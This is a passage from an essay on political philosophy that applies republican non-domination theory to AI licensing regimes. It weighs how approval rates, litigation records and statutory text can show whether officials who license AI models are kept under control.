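Simpson's argument would make the second premise true of every licensing regime, with no need for evidence. But the premise would then also be true of a country that had never thought of licensing AI, so it would give nobody a reason to choose between licensing and no licensing. Simpson uses the argument against the republican definition of freedom, not against particular laws. He concludes that the definition must be wrong, and that being free always depends partly on other people's civic virtue.

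Lovett and Pettit reply that a group can lack an ability even if its members have all the necessary strength. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours would be strong enough together to attack her successfully, and two of them would like to. But they can't unless each knows that the other is willing and they have some plan, such as a place to meet. Asking around for an accomplice would be risky in a decent neighbourhood. So the two are not yet able to attack her, though they might become able to.

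On this reply, whether Simpson's three kind masters dominate the slave depends on what they know about each other, which Simpson does not tell us. They already do if each knows that another would join in, and how. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a "capable" team. They think citizens can be a capable team for resisting a government, because civic groups are ready to organise protests and people remember earlier protests that succeeded. The same habits would isolate anyone who tried to raise a mob against one person.

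The same questions apply to Courtland. Suppose the court orders the director to license a model, but she and the police chief would both prefer to shut the company down. To defy the court, they need to know that they can rely on each other and on the staff who would have to carry out the shutdown. They may well know this if officials in their country have ignored judges before and kept their jobs, but if the last official who tried it went to prison, each would be afraid to raise the subject. Two countries with identical licensing statutes could therefore deserve different verdicts. Lovett and Pettit themselves doubt that citizens can control a government that intimidates them, or one whose abuses they no longer care about.

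Their reply is less convincing when the group is small, because three masters could easily learn each other's wishes. Lovett and Pettit grant that the slave would then have reason to fear them, but say this is because the masters are likely to form a team, not because they already have the power. It is hard to believe that the slave's freedom depends on whether the masters have talked yet. Still, the reply restores a role for evidence, because we can investigate how easily a few senior officials could agree to ignore a court. Simpson continued the dispute in a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

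### Approval rates and court records

Statistics are easy to misread, though they seem to offer a quicker way to check a regime. For example, critics called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which also authorises wiretaps of individual suspects, a rubber stamp because it rejected 11 of the nearly 34,000 applications it received between 1979 and 2012.

In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that these figures left out most of its work. They covered only final applications, and government lawyers often changed or withdrew an application after the court's staff raised problems. In a three-month count that year, the court found that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. A court may therefore be strict even though it rejects almost no applications, if applicants know what it will accept.

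The court may also be missing problems in the applications it approves. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, all of which the court had approved. The inspector general then examined 25 other applications and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in every one, though the department later judged nearly all of them immaterial. The judges had only the government's account, with no lawyer for the target to challenge it. The approval rate could not have revealed these problems, which the inspector general found by comparing the applications with the underlying files.

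A licensing office's 3% refusal rate doesn't show how much the office interferes with developers, because they may submit only models they know will pass, or drop an application after an unfriendly phone call from the office.

The results of lawsuits can be just as misleading, because people choose which disputes to take to court. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, two scholars of law and economics, explained this effect in 1984. Suppose Courtland's office refuses 20 applications over several years. Twelve refusals are plainly lawful, so the applicants' lawyers advise them not to sue. Four are plainly unlawful, and the office backs down as soon as it gets a lawyer's letter. The remaining four are close and go to court, where the office wins two and loses two.

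Now suppose parliament tells the judges to defer much more to the office. Some refusals that used to be close cases become plainly lawful, and some that used to be plainly unlawful become close cases. The parties still settle or abandon the easy cases, and applicants still win about half of the rest, even though the court now controls the office much less.

Priest and Klein's result assumes that both sides have about the same amount at stake and can estimate their chances reasonably well. Governments often have more at stake, because a defeat may bind them in later cases, so they have a reason to give way before a judge can rule. Applicants who will need another licence next year have a reason not to sue. The record of decided cases leaves out disputes like Legion's, which ended when the government lifted its order. It includes the two conflicting rulings on the Pentagon's designation of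 Anthropic, an unusually bitter dispute involving a company that is richer than most.

*Freedman*'s rule that the censor must go to court would improve the evidence as well as protect applicants. If every refusal had to go before a judge, nobody could choose which disputes reached court, and researchers could learn more about the office from the share of refusals that judges overturned. They would still need to know which applications never reached a decision.

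### How much control, and whose

Researchers could agree on every fact about Courtland, including that its court corrects nine out of ten wrongful refusals within six weeks, and still disagree about whether this is enough. Under Lovett and Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection from one another if, by the most demanding local standards, they can look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. For decisions by the state, Pettit uses the tough luck test. Both tests depend on what counts as a good reason, which a correction rate of 90% cannot settle. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, considers the republican requirement of protection too vague to determine definitively whether anyone could meet it.

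The vagueness matters little in extreme cases. An office whose mistakes nobody can correct fails by any republican standard, and Courtland does better than Norland. It matters more when regimes have different strengths. Pettit lists several ways domination can vary, including how severe the interference could be, how much the interfering party would risk, and whether its power is lasting or depends on a passing opportunity. One country might give a few large companies an appeal within a week, while another gives everyone an appeal that takes a year. To rank them, somebody has to decide whether speed or breadth matters more.

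A checklist has the same problem. Rost proposes six conditions, including non-domination, for judging an artificial system that would govern people, and treats failing any one as enough to reject the proposal. But Rost accepts that existing unelected institutions do not meet all six perfectly, so anyone using the list must still judge how large a shortfall counts as failure.

Evidence also cannot settle who must share control. Researchers could establish that Nurul, the data-centre owner in Johor, has no way to challenge an American refusal to let her buy chips, but the same methods could not show that the United States owes her a way to do so. Giving more control to one group can mean giving less to another. Bryan points out a tension between entrenching protections against domination and leaving citizens free to direct the state. If Courtland's parliament cannot repeal the right of appeal,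 applicants are safer, but voters can no longer decide whether to keep that right.

The objection can still be debated despite these disagreements. An objector who accepts the evidence about Courtland but calls its controls inadequate has to say what would be adequate, and apply the same standard elsewhere. If a medicines regulator's decision to block a drug is subject to the same appeal, and the objector sees no domination there, we can ask why AI developers are entitled to more protection. The objector might answer, for example, that a model is closer to speech than a drug is, but would then need that argument as well as the one about uncontrolled power.

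### Judging a regime and judging a bill

A bill has only its text to examine, whereas an office that has operated for ten years also has files, former staff and disappointed applicants. Reading the text can reveal that a safeguard is missing, but not that one will work. For example, the text of the FRONTIER Act shows that most challenges to a provisional order would have to wait for a final one, but not whether a future Secretary would publish her testing methods or how strictly judges would read "imminent". An opponent can therefore sometimes make a strong case for the second premise from the text alone, while a supporter needs other evidence to rebut it.

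That evidence might come from how the same department has used similar powers, how long the same courts usually take, or what happened to a similar safeguard in another statute. It will support a forecast about the controls on officials, not about whether licensing will prevent disasters.

Pettit's two kinds of possibility apply before and after the bill becomes law. Until Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has no power under it and so dominates nobody through it. Opponents can only warn that she might, and that warning should be weighed by how likely that is. If the bill became law without adequate controls, people would be under her power from the first day it applied, even before she issued an order, and opponents could prove their point without waiting for an abuse.

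Legislators also have to compare a bill with the alternatives. Lovett and Pettit suggest designing institutions to maximise the non-domination people can expect. Suppose the evidence gives a bill's appeal process a 70% chance of working as intended. That might be good enough if the only alternative were to leave developers with unchecked power over the public. But a 70% chance would be a poor reason to pass the bill unchanged if a short amendment could raise the chance to 90%.

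Legislators can also make the second premise easier to check later. A licensing statute could require the office to record refusals it considered and abandoned, and to publish how many applications developers changed or withdrew. It could also fund outside researchers to interview applicants and keep their names from the office. Without such records, people might still be arguing ten years later about whether anyone had controlled the office or whether its directors had just behaved well.
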